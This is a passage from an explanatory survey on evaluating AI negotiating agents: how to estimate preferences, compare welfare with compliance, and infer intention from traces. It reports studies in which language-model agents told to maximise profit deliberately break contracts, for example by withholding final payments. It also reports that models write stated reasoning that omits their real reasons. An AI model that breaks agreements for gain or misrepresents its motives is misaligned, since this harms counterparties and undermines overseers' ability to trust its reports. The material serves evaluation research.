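Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated negotiation about a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. GPT-4.1 played all the parties, in 500 runs for each method:

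| Method | Mean squared error of one party's estimates | Runs with full agreement when all parties used the method |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and offers | 159 | 62% |
| Offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 163 | 32% |
| No explicit estimates | Not applicable | 37% |

Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 12.6 points with statements and offers, and 13.7 with offers only. Adding statements therefore improved the estimates modestly, but not for every party. Offers alone gave better estimates of the mayor's preferences, and the direct guesses were best for the environmental group. On average, the direct guesses were almost as accurate as the combined method, but agreement was less common with them than with no explicit estimates.

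The method assumes that what the parties say is broadly true. If a customer pretended to care about delivery so that it could later give way on it in return for a lower price, the method would estimate its preferences incorrectly. The method also doesn't estimate the parties' reservation values, the lowest utilities at which they would accept a deal. An evaluator could therefore learn that the customer cares more about price than delivery and still not know whether the customer was better off with the deal than without it.

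### What each criterion requires

Identifying a Pareto improvement requires knowing only whether each party gained or lost, while calculating a welfare sum also requires knowing how much. Suppose a customer reliably chooses what is best for it and has bought ten crates at 120 before. If nothing relevant has changed, an evaluator can conclude that the customer gained by buying ten crates at 100 compared with no trade, without knowing whether they were worth 121 or 200 to the customer.

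The sum also needs a common scale, which we can't infer from choices. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. In the trade where the customer lost 20 and the supplier gained 40, the sum rose by 20. If we multiply the customer's utilities by three, the customer loses 60 and the sum falls by 20. Either way, the customer makes the same choices and the trade is not a Pareto improvement.

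When a change affects many people, the welfare sum is easier to check than a Pareto improvement, because an evaluator can calculate it from the average gain. A randomised trial can estimate that average, but it usually can't establish who was harmed. Random errors in people's reports also tend to cancel out in the average. Suppose each of 400 customers gained 10 from a new purchasing agent, and their reported gains have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The average of the reports will probably be within 2 of the true average. But about 123 of the customers (31 per cent) will seem to have lost, so an evaluator who relied on the individual reports would wrongly conclude that the change was not a Pareto improvement.

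Averaging doesn't help if the errors all go in the same direction. If the customers expect a refund for bad results and each understates its gain by 15, the average will be about −5, and collecting more reports will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

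## What happens when compliance and welfare are measured in the same agents?

Sajja and colleagues used ContractSim, the simulated catering market described earlier, to measure both how often language models keep their contracts and how much each side gains.

### How the catering games work

The customer orders pizza, pasta and soup. It pays in six of the eleven weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five weeks in between. Six environments combine three levels of uncertainty with two levels of dish values and starting capital. At the highest level of uncertainty, ingredient prices change between production weeks, up to half of an order may fail to arrive, and stored ingredients may spoil. The customer's private type includes its dish values, and the caterer's includes the probabilities of these mishaps.

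Bad luck can defeat any plan, so Sajja and colleagues count a pair of strategies as compliant if it keeps the contract with a probability of at least 95 per cent. They computed three strategies to compare with the language models:

- A complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract.
- An exploiter pays or delivers nothing and takes whatever the other side provides.
- A conditional complier keeps the contract until it observes a violation by the other side, and then stops performing.

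The language models first negotiated 162 times. To test performance separately, the researchers had an optimiser write 180 contracts under which neither side could expect to lose. They then ran 4,860 games, with 27 pairings of players for each contract. In two-thirds of these games a language model faced a computed strategy, and in the rest the computed strategies faced one another.

The study's measures differ in how much information they require:

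| Measure | Meaning | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Share of weeks in which a player met its obligations | Trace and contract |
| Unilateral breach | Whether a player broke the contract before the other did | Trace and contract |
| Utility | What the player ended up with | Trace and the player's type |
| Compliant utility | Utility without the gains from weeks of violation | Trace, contract and the player's type |
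| Regret | How much more a conditional complier would have earned in the player's place | All of these, a model of the environment, the other player's strategy and a second simulated run |
| Probability of satisfaction | Chance that two conditional compliers would keep the contract | Contract, the caterer's type, a model of the environment and computed strategies |
| Mutual benefit | Whether each side can expect at least as much as from no deal | Contract, both types, a model, computed strategies and the no-deal baseline |
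| Efficiency | Whether another contract would help one side without hurting the other | The same, plus a search through other contracts |

Only the top two measures are rule checks. The bottom three don't use the log of payments and deliveries, because they evaluate the contract before anyone performs it.

Regret compares the actual run with a second run that starts from the same random seed. Even in a simulator, this comparison is not an exact counterfactual, because different choices can use the random numbers differently, and the caterer may then face different prices and spoilage in the second run.

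### Contracts that leave one side worse off

In 24 of the 159 contracts that the language models agreed on (the 15 per cent mentioned earlier), at least one party could expect to be worse off than with no deal, even if both behaved as conditional compliers. An auditor who checked only compliance would not have objected to these contracts.

In the environment with high uncertainty and low dish values, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. Seven did when uncertainty was high but dish values were also high, and all nine did in the other four environments. The baseline was also easy to beat, because without a deal the customer would buy its minimum number of dishes from an outside provider at exactly what they were worth to it, leaving it no better off than if it had kept its money. More of the contracts would have failed this test if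 the outside provider had charged less.

Private information doesn't fully explain these results. Sajja and colleagues also tested a simple negotiating program that opens with ambitious demands and gradually lowers them. It had no information about the other side's type, yet it found mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty. The language models passed over a better offer and later accepted a worse one in up to 28 per cent of negotiations when playing the customer, and in 14 to 32 per cent when playing the caterer. They also left out clauses for mishaps, such as permission to make up a missing dish the following week. When the researchers suggested such clauses, the models added some, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep.

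### How often the models broke their contracts

In the performance games, the prompts told the models to maximise their own utility or profit. The table shows what they did when the other side was a conditional complier:

| Role | Player | Games with a unilateral breach | Utility | Compliant utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 | 339 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 | 342 |
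| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366 | 336 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | 344 | 344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 54 | 41 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 41 | 40 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 55 | 45 |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 3% | 49 | 49 |

Five of the six language-model players earned more than the conditional complier in the same role, but none did once Sajja and colleagues removed the gains from breach. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived. Before any breach by the caterer, it made 83 per cent of the payments it owed, so its conduct looks better when compliance is averaged over weeks than when broken contracts are counted.

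The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. In the uncertain environments, the models broke contracts with a 95 per cent probability of satisfaction about as readily as those with a 55 per cent probability. The main games also shared one random seed, which was probably a lucky one, since the conditional complier failed in only 3 per cent of games although many of the contracts carried a much higher risk by design. (Whether the models broke their contracts deliberately is a separate question.)

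The researchers told some models not to violate the contract first and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. They told others that the game was repeated and that a violation might lose them future contracts. Both instructions greatly reduced unilateral breach, to rates between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. With either instruction, the customers' utility fell towards the conditional complier's, though Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed above it by continuing to breach. The caterers' utility fell well below the conditional complier's. A computed strategy could keep the same contracts with a smaller loss of utility, so the caterers' losses came partly from poor planning, not only from honesty.

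Sajja and colleagues also proved that real repetition can make compliance worthwhile. Suppose that both sides always detect a breach and then never trade again. Let R be a player's utility from a trade in which both comply, T its utility from exploiting a complier, and P its utility when neither complies. Compliance pays if the player values the next trade at no less than

(T − R) / (T − P)

times the present one. For example, if the customer receives crates worth 130 every month and pays 100 afterwards, then R is 30, T is 130 and P is 0. The threshold is 100/130, or about 0.77, so a customer that values next month's trade at less than 77 per cent of this month's would keep the 100.

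### Why payments cancel

Payments reduce the customer's utility and raise the caterer's by the same amount, so they cancel when we add the two:

welfare sum = budget + value of the dishes delivered − cost of the ingredients

A customer who withholds the last payment after the last delivery has plainly broken the contract. The caterer loses exactly what the customer keeps, so the welfare sum doesn't change. Earlier payments can affect the sum because the caterer may need the money for ingredients. The games between computed strategies show how much this matters. These are average gains compared with no deal:

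| Customer | Caterer | Customer's gain | Caterer's gain | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional complier | Conditional complier | +143.8 | +49.0 | +192.8 |
| Complier | Exploiter | −145.4 | +145.4 | 0 |
| Exploiter | Complier | +65.0 | −28.4 | +36.6 |

In the middle row, the caterer takes the money and delivers nothing, and the sum is the same as without a deal. In the bottom row, the customer pays nothing, but the sum is higher than without a deal because the caterer spends its own capital on food that the customer values, though the caterer would have been better off refusing the contract.

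A missed delivery, by contrast, can reduce the caterer's and customer's combined payoff. One of the study's contracts requires two of each dish in every production week and sets the six payments at 62, 68, 12, 31, 1 and 6. By the last production week, only the payment of 6 remains. The dishes due that week are worth 70 to the customer, and their ingredients cost between 16 and 32 if the caterer has none in stock and everything it orders arrives. If the caterer stops, it forgoes the 6 but saves the cost of ingredients, so it gains between 10 and 26. The customer goes without dishes worth 70 but keeps the 6, so it loses 64, and the combined payoff falls by between 38 and 54. In one game, a caterer played by Claude Opus 5 followed similar reasoning, delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients and then stopping.

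A monitor would report a violation in both cases. The payment schedule isn't part of the formula for the sum, but it determines when a caterer profits from abandoning a contract that is still worth performing.

### Breaches that raise welfare

Some breaches increase the welfare sum. In law and economics, a breach is efficient if others gain more from it than the party who was promised performance loses. Suppose the supplier can make only ten crates, and the customer has paid 100 for them and values them at 130. A second buyer values them at 210 and offers 200. If the supplier sells to the second buyer, refunds the 100 and adds 30 in compensation, the customer still gains 30 compared with no trade. The supplier earns 200 − 60 − 30 = 110 instead of 40, and the second buyer gains 10. This is a Pareto improvement for the three of them over delivery to the customer, although the supplier broke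 its promise.

Lawyers call compensation of this size expectation damages, because it leaves the customer as well off as it expected to be if the supplier delivered. A supplier that must pay them will breach only if it gains more than the customer loses. But the court has to know that the crates were worth 130 to the customer. If it ordered only a refund, the supplier would also break the contract for a buyer who valued the crates at 110 and offered 105. The supplier and the new buyer would each gain 5, but the customer would lose 30.

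Keeping or breaking a rule can therefore go with a good or a bad outcome. In the table, crates that reach the customer are compared with no trade, and breaches are compared with what would have followed from keeping the contract:

| Rule | What happens | Customer | Supplier | Second buyer | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The supplier delivers crates worth 130 to the customer | +30 | +40 | – | +70 |
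| Kept | The supplier delivers crates worth only 50 to the customer | −50 | +40 | – | −10 |
| Broken | The supplier sells to the second buyer and compensates the customer | 0 | +70 | +10 | +80 |
| Broken | The supplier keeps the 100 and makes no crates | −130 | +60 | – | −70 |

Critics of efficient breach object that a promise creates a duty to perform, not just a choice between performing and paying. They also point out that legal costs and low estimates of the loss often leave the injured party with less than it lost. If the parties can renegotiate, the supplier can instead pay the customer to release it from the contract, which breaks no rule. ContractSim has no refunds and allows no renegotiation, so neither side can compensate the other for a breach.

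### Reaching agreement and reaching an efficient agreement

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark that focuses on the quality of agreements rather than whether agents later keep them. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. The agents negotiate a price and terms such as delivery time, return policy or lease length, and each agent has private weights that convert every term into a monetary value.

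The price cancels out of the joint gain here too, so the agents can increase that gain only by changing the other terms. If faster delivery of the crates is worth 15 to the customer and costs the supplier 5, agreeing to it adds 10 to the joint gain. A price increase between 5 and 15 then leaves neither side worse off. If one buyer and one seller can adjust the price freely, a contract between them is therefore Pareto efficient exactly when it maximizes their joint gain.

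| Model | Negotiations that ran out of time | Average share of the maximum joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

The last column counts a negotiation as zero if it fails or if the deal leaves one side worse off than no deal. The average share was higher among the contracts that the agents agreed on, ranging from 57 per cent for InternVL3-38B to 67 per cent for Gemini. Only one of Gemini's 160 negotiations ran out of time, far too few to explain the drop from 67 to 54 per cent. More than a tenth of its negotiations therefore probably ended in a deal that hurt one side, as some did in ContractSim.

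Few agreements came close to the Pareto frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got within 5 per cent of the maximum joint gain most often, in 21.2 per cent of cases, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Many of Claude's efficient contracts split the gains unevenly, and no model reached contracts that were both efficient and fairly evenly split in more than 8.9 per cent of cases.

More information about the other side may not close this gap. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate car sales with ten terms, and gave some of them a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The negotiators' reasoning showed that they had understood the list. When both sides had a list, the sum of their utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 1.10 to 1.15. When only the seller had one, the buyer gained and the seller lost.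 The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on the parties' preferences, so an evaluator who inferred preferences from such agreements could be badly misled.

In both of these studies, as in ContractSim, the researchers knew the utilities because they had assigned them. They also chose the form of the utilities, which can affect the results. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same AgenticPay contracts with diminishing returns on the non-price terms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini on the product of the two sides' gains.

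### Learning from records which norms help

An operator with many records could look for a statistical link between compliance and good results. This is the idea behind norm revision, in which a system changes its norms or penalties in response to what happens. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The network uses a system's records to estimate how likely the system is to achieve its objectives when agents obey a norm and when they violate it. The method combines these estimates with estimates of the agents' preferences to decide how to change the sanctions. The paper tests the method in a traffic simulator.

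Suppose a marketplace takes reported customer satisfaction as its objective and examines 1,000 crate orders:

| Weather | Satisfied customers, deadline kept | Satisfied customers, deadline missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 684 of 760 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Storm | 12 of 40 (30%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| All orders | 696 of 800 (87%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

Storms both delay the vans and spoil the goods. In the same weather, customers are equally satisfied whether or not the crates arrive on time. If this pattern reflects the actual causes, making suppliers punctual would not raise satisfaction. An operator who saw only the bottom row might conclude that punctuality makes customers much more satisfied and raise the fine for lateness. Recording the weather solves the problem in this example, but there may be other common causes that nobody has recorded.

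A causal link between compliance and welfare for one agent may not hold for a whole system. In ContractSim, the customers that breached most often also earned the most. A system that revised its norms to raise customers' utility might therefore stop enforcing the final payment. But the caterers in those games followed fixed strategies and had signed without knowing how their customers would behave. If every customer withheld the last payment, caterers would ask for more money in advance or refuse to sign, and the old records contain no examples of this. To measure these effects, the operator could vary the penalty at random between separate towns, as in the trial of purchasing agents, and compare how suppliers and customers fare.

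## What can a trace show about an agent's intention?

Suppose two suppliers have each taken 100 from a customer and failed to deliver the ten crates by the end of week 3. One supplier made the crates on time, but they spoiled in its cold store. The other used its machine for a more profitable order and never started on this one. In both cases the customer's log contains a payment and no delivery, so a monitor that works from this log must report "violated".

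If the log also recorded the cold store's temperature and the number of crates made each week, anyone could tell which of these two suppliers had tried to fill the order. It would be harder to establish why the cold store failed. The supplier may have overlooked a worn part, or left it in place to have an excuse to drop the order.

The same problem arises with statements. Suppose two suppliers each write "the van left this morning". Both statements are true, and both vans arrive a day after the deadline because the road is closed. One supplier didn't know about the closure and wanted the customer to have somebody at the dock. The other knew and wanted to stop the customer from ordering from the rival. Both kept a rule against false statements, and the transcripts of their messages are identical.

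Intention and compliance can come apart in several ways:

| Failure | Example | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breach without intent | The crates spoil, and the supplier misses the deadline | Violated |
| Bad intent without breach | The supplier plans to sell the crates to anyone who offers more, but nobody does, so it delivers them on time | Satisfied |
| Keeping the letter of a rule while defeating its aim | The contract requires ten crates, and the supplier delivers ten that are a quarter full | Satisfied |

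A better-worded contract would prohibit the quarter-full crates. But an evaluator would still need to know what the contract was for, and whether the supplier understood that, before calling the delivery an evasion. A supplier that always packs its crates this way may have misread the order. No wording of the delivery rule would expose the supplier that planned to sell to someone else, because it delivered exactly what it had promised.

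### A test for intention

In 2018 Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who later worked on ContractSim, published a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as willing to do something else had that outcome been certain anyway. Let EU stand for the utility that the agent expects, given its own beliefs. The agent intended outcome O by doing a if some alternative action a′ satisfies

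EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it) ≥ EU(a)

The full definition adds conditions for outcomes that matter to the agent only in combination.

In the example of the message about the van, suppose each supplier expects to gain 40 from the sale and writing the message costs it 1. The misleading supplier believes that without a message the customer would cancel and go to the rival. The informative supplier believes the customer would wait anyway, but that finding nobody at the dock would mean a second trip costing 10.

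| What the supplier does | Misleading supplier expects | Informative supplier expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the message | 39 | 39 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 30 |
| Sends nothing, but the customer is certain to keep the order | 40 | 30 |
| Sends nothing, but somebody is certain to be at the dock | 0 | 40 |

If the customer were certain to keep the order, the misleading supplier would stay silent and save the 1 it spends on writing, so it wrote the message to keep the order. The informative supplier would still write in that case, and would stay silent only if somebody were certain to be at the dock. To call the misleading supplier's message deceptive, we must also know that the supplier knew the road was closed.

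The evaluator thus needs to know the agent's beliefs, the actions open to it, and what it would have done if the message had served no purpose, none of which is in the trace. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a similar definition and applies it to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Because the agent is software, an evaluator can sometimes test what it would have done directly, for example by rerunning the supplier's agent with a note that the customer's order is firm. If the agent no longer sends the message, it probably sent the original to keep the order. The note must not change anything else that matters to the agent, which is hard to ensure in ordinary language.

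The definition also separates an aim from a foreseen side effect. A supplier that keeps the 100 and makes no crates saves 60. If the customer were certain to go without crates whatever the supplier did, the supplier would still make none, so the customer's loss was not its aim. But it knowingly broke the contract, and a court or a customer may not care about the difference.

### The intention quotient

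Some older AI programs stored their goals explicitly, so an investigator could read their intentions from the code. Programs that learn from data usually don't store goals this way. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a way to look for evidence of intention in such a program after it has caused harm. They treat an intention as a state of the world that the agent plans towards, and they measure how closely the agent acts like one doing all it can to reach that state.

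The method has five steps:

1. The investigator models the situation as a Markov decision process and selects the event in question, such as a missed deadline.
2. For each state in the trace, software calculates the highest and lowest probability of the event that any policy could achieve, P_max and P_min, and the probability under the agent's own policy, P_agent. The investigator can exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison, such as stopping a car when nobody is near.
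3. The difference between the extremes is the scope of agency, σ = P_max − P_min. It measures how much the agent could affect the event.
4. The intention quotient is the position of the agent's policy between the extremes, ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). It is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 if it makes the event as unlikely as it can.
5. The investigator averages σ over the trace, and averages ρ with σ as the weight, so that states where the agent had more influence count for more: ρ(trace) = Σσρ / Σσ.

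Suppose a supplier's machine can break down, and the event is that week 3 ends without ten crates. The supplier idles for most of the first two weeks and then works harder:

| Week | P_min | P_max | P_agent | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The average scope of agency is 0.53. The weighted quotient is (0.72 + 0.54 + 0.02) / 1.6 = 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a simple average. The supplier's late effort hardly lowers the quotient, because by week 3 the supplier could do little to prevent the delay. A supplier that had worked as fast as possible throughout and lost its crates to spoilage would have a quotient of 0, although the customer's log would be the same.

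In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope of agency was at least 0.5. They call these results "evidence" because an agent that acts at random can resemble one with a purpose. An agent that intends the event can also have a quotient below 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba lists three possible reasons: the agent's training ended too early, it was balancing several goals, or its model of the environment was slightly wrong. He adds that investigators can set the thresholds to match the standard of proof they need, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

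### When one trace is not enough

The experiment simulated a car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the car's view. The quotient on the original trace was 0.73, but the result was inconclusive because the scope of agency was only 0.18, meaning the car could do little to change the outcome.

The method then generates similar traces that also end in a collision. An expert can propose them by asking questions such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. Software can also produce them by changing selected features of the situation or by searching for traces close to the original. In the experiment, the software varied where the road was slippery, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With five added traces, the quotient averaged 0.78 and the scope of agency 0.33.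 With 20, they reached 0.84 and 0.50, which was enough to find the behaviour intentional.

The researchers repeated the analysis with three driving policies that the original trace could barely distinguish:

| Policy | Traces analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
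| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The added traces change the question slightly, from how the car behaved on that road to how it behaves in similar situations. The answer depends on which situations count as similar, because a dry road and a clear view give the car more control. The method also stops as soon as the averages reach the thresholds, so a car close to a threshold has several chances to cross it. An auditor who acts as soon as an error interval looks bad has the same problem.

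The thresholds also affect whether an agent counts as committed to an event. Cano Córdoba calls an agent committed if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. The idle supplier's quotient dropped to 0.20 in week 3, when the chance of a missed deadline was at least 90 per cent. If "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, week 3 counts and the supplier was not committed to missing the deadline, but if it means at least 80 per cent, week 3 is excluded and the supplier was committed.

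All these calculations require a correct model of everything relevant in the environment and the agent's policy, including what it would do in situations that never occurred. If the agent is a neural network, somebody must translate its decisions into that model. If it acts partly at random, they must also sample its decisions many times. The calculations can't be done for a human supplier, because there is no policy to run.

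Even with a policy and a perfect model, the quotient leaves out what the agent believed. A car with a faulty sensor might drive towards a pedestrian because it registers an empty road, and its quotient could be as high as if it were aiming for the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim only that the quotient gives incomplete evidence of intention. The quotient also can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. The supplier that saved 60 by making no crates has a quotient of 1 for the event "the customer gets nothing", the same as a supplier that wanted to ruin the customer.

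### How far behaviour reveals beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that more observations of an agent may not reveal what it believes, even under favourable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's preferences if nobody knows how rational it is. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, that the observer can measure the agent's utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observer still doesn't know the rest of the agent's world model, its internal picture of what causes what.

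In an example from the paper, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Its designers then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of ordinary patients have. Two world models fit everything the observer has recorded. The success rates in this table follow from the equations in the example:

| Patients and world model | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | The system chooses |
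|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

More records of ordinary patients wouldn't help, because both models predict the same records. The observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose for the new patients, or which one it believes is better for them.

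Behaviour can still rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when it can for changes of this kind. The observer has to assume that one treatment fails and the other works for everyone whose blood pressure would not naturally have been at the fixed level. In the example, 40 per cent of all patients had that blood pressure and succeeded with B, so in the worst case B works for only 40 per cent of the new patients. For A, 20 per cent had that blood pressure and succeeded, but in the best case A also works for the 60 per cent with a different blood pressure, so it could work for 80 per cent.

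Now suppose that 90 per cent of ordinary patients already had that blood pressure, and that the share of all ordinary patients who both had it and were treated successfully was 80 per cent with B and 30 per cent with A. In the worst case, B works for 80 per cent of the new patients. In the best case, A works for 40 per cent, which is the 30 per cent plus the 10 per cent who didn't have that blood pressure. The observer can then be sure that the system won't choose A. So predictions are more reliable when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

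Bellot and colleagues also report a proof that you can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Whether an agent believes it is doing harm depends on what it thinks would have happened otherwise, as in the comparisons with a default action described earlier. For example, a supplier's agent could ship the same crates that are close to spoiling whether it believes the customer will use them at once or believes they will go to waste.

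### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is another kind of evidence about their intentions. Sajja and colleagues recorded it in ContractSim and used a language model to help classify the breaches. Their analysis, which they describe as preliminary, classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6 per cent of caterers'.

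The difference fits the two roles. A customer only has to pay, so it can hardly break the contract by accident unless it misreads the terms or runs out of money. A caterer can fall short because of spoilage, lost ingredients or poor planning. If the classification is right, an auditor who treated every breach as deliberate would misjudge 6 of 100 customer breaches and 44 of 100 caterer breaches. The customer couldn't correct these errors from its own records because they don't show spoilage.

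A model that broke a contract because the breach was profitable was following its instruction to maximise its own utility or profit, so some responsibility may lie with whoever wrote the instruction. Calling such a breach "deliberate" doesn't mean that the model was trying to hurt the other side.

The reasoning written in a trace is not a reliable account of what led to a decision. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with language models of the time. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. An agent might likewise withhold a payment for a reason it never writes down, or later describe a planning error as a strategy.

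An explicit plan to breach, written before the breach, is stronger evidence of intention than the lack of a plan is evidence against it, because an agent can leave its motive out of the trace. An evaluator can also check the text against behaviour. If a caterer writes that it is stopping because the last payment is too small, the evaluator can rerun the same week with a larger payment. If the caterer then delivers, its stated reason at least predicts its behaviour, but if it still doesn't, the cause may have been something else, such as running out of ingredients.

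### Rules that ignore intention

Many legal rules avoid these difficulties by making intention irrelevant. Under strict liability, people are responsible for a result even if they neither intended it nor were careless. In English and American law, a party that fails to perform a contract is generally liable for damages without proof of fault, although certain events can excuse it. Under this rule, a court needs only the customer's log and the terms of the contract to establish that the two late suppliers breached it.

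Strict liability works well when the purpose is to compensate the customer and the supplier can control the risk. Suppose spoilage ruins one order in ten, and each time the supplier must refund the 100 and pay 30 for the customer's lost gain. This costs the supplier an average of 13 per order, so a better cold store that prevents the spoilage saves money if it costs less than that. The same liability discourages a supplier from dropping an order on purpose. The operator of a ContractSim caterer would therefore have a reason to correct both its planning errors and its willingness to breach, without anyone having to classify its breaches first.

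A customer who has been compensated still has to decide whether to use the supplier again, and the reason for the breach matters to that decision. The supplier with the faulty cold store can repair it, but the one that dropped the order for a more profitable job may do the same whenever a better offer arrives. Intention also matters when damages are too small to deter a breach, or when the supplier can't pay them. Some prohibitions, such as those against fraud, are partly about what a person knew or meant, so ignoring intention would change the rules. If every supplier whose true statement misled a customer were liable, the one that hadn't heard about the closed road would be liable too, and suppliers might stop sending useful messages.

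Strict liability for missed deliveries also doesn't apply to a supplier that planned to sell a customer's crates to a higher bidder but never found one. The customer received all ten crates on time and has no loss to claim for.
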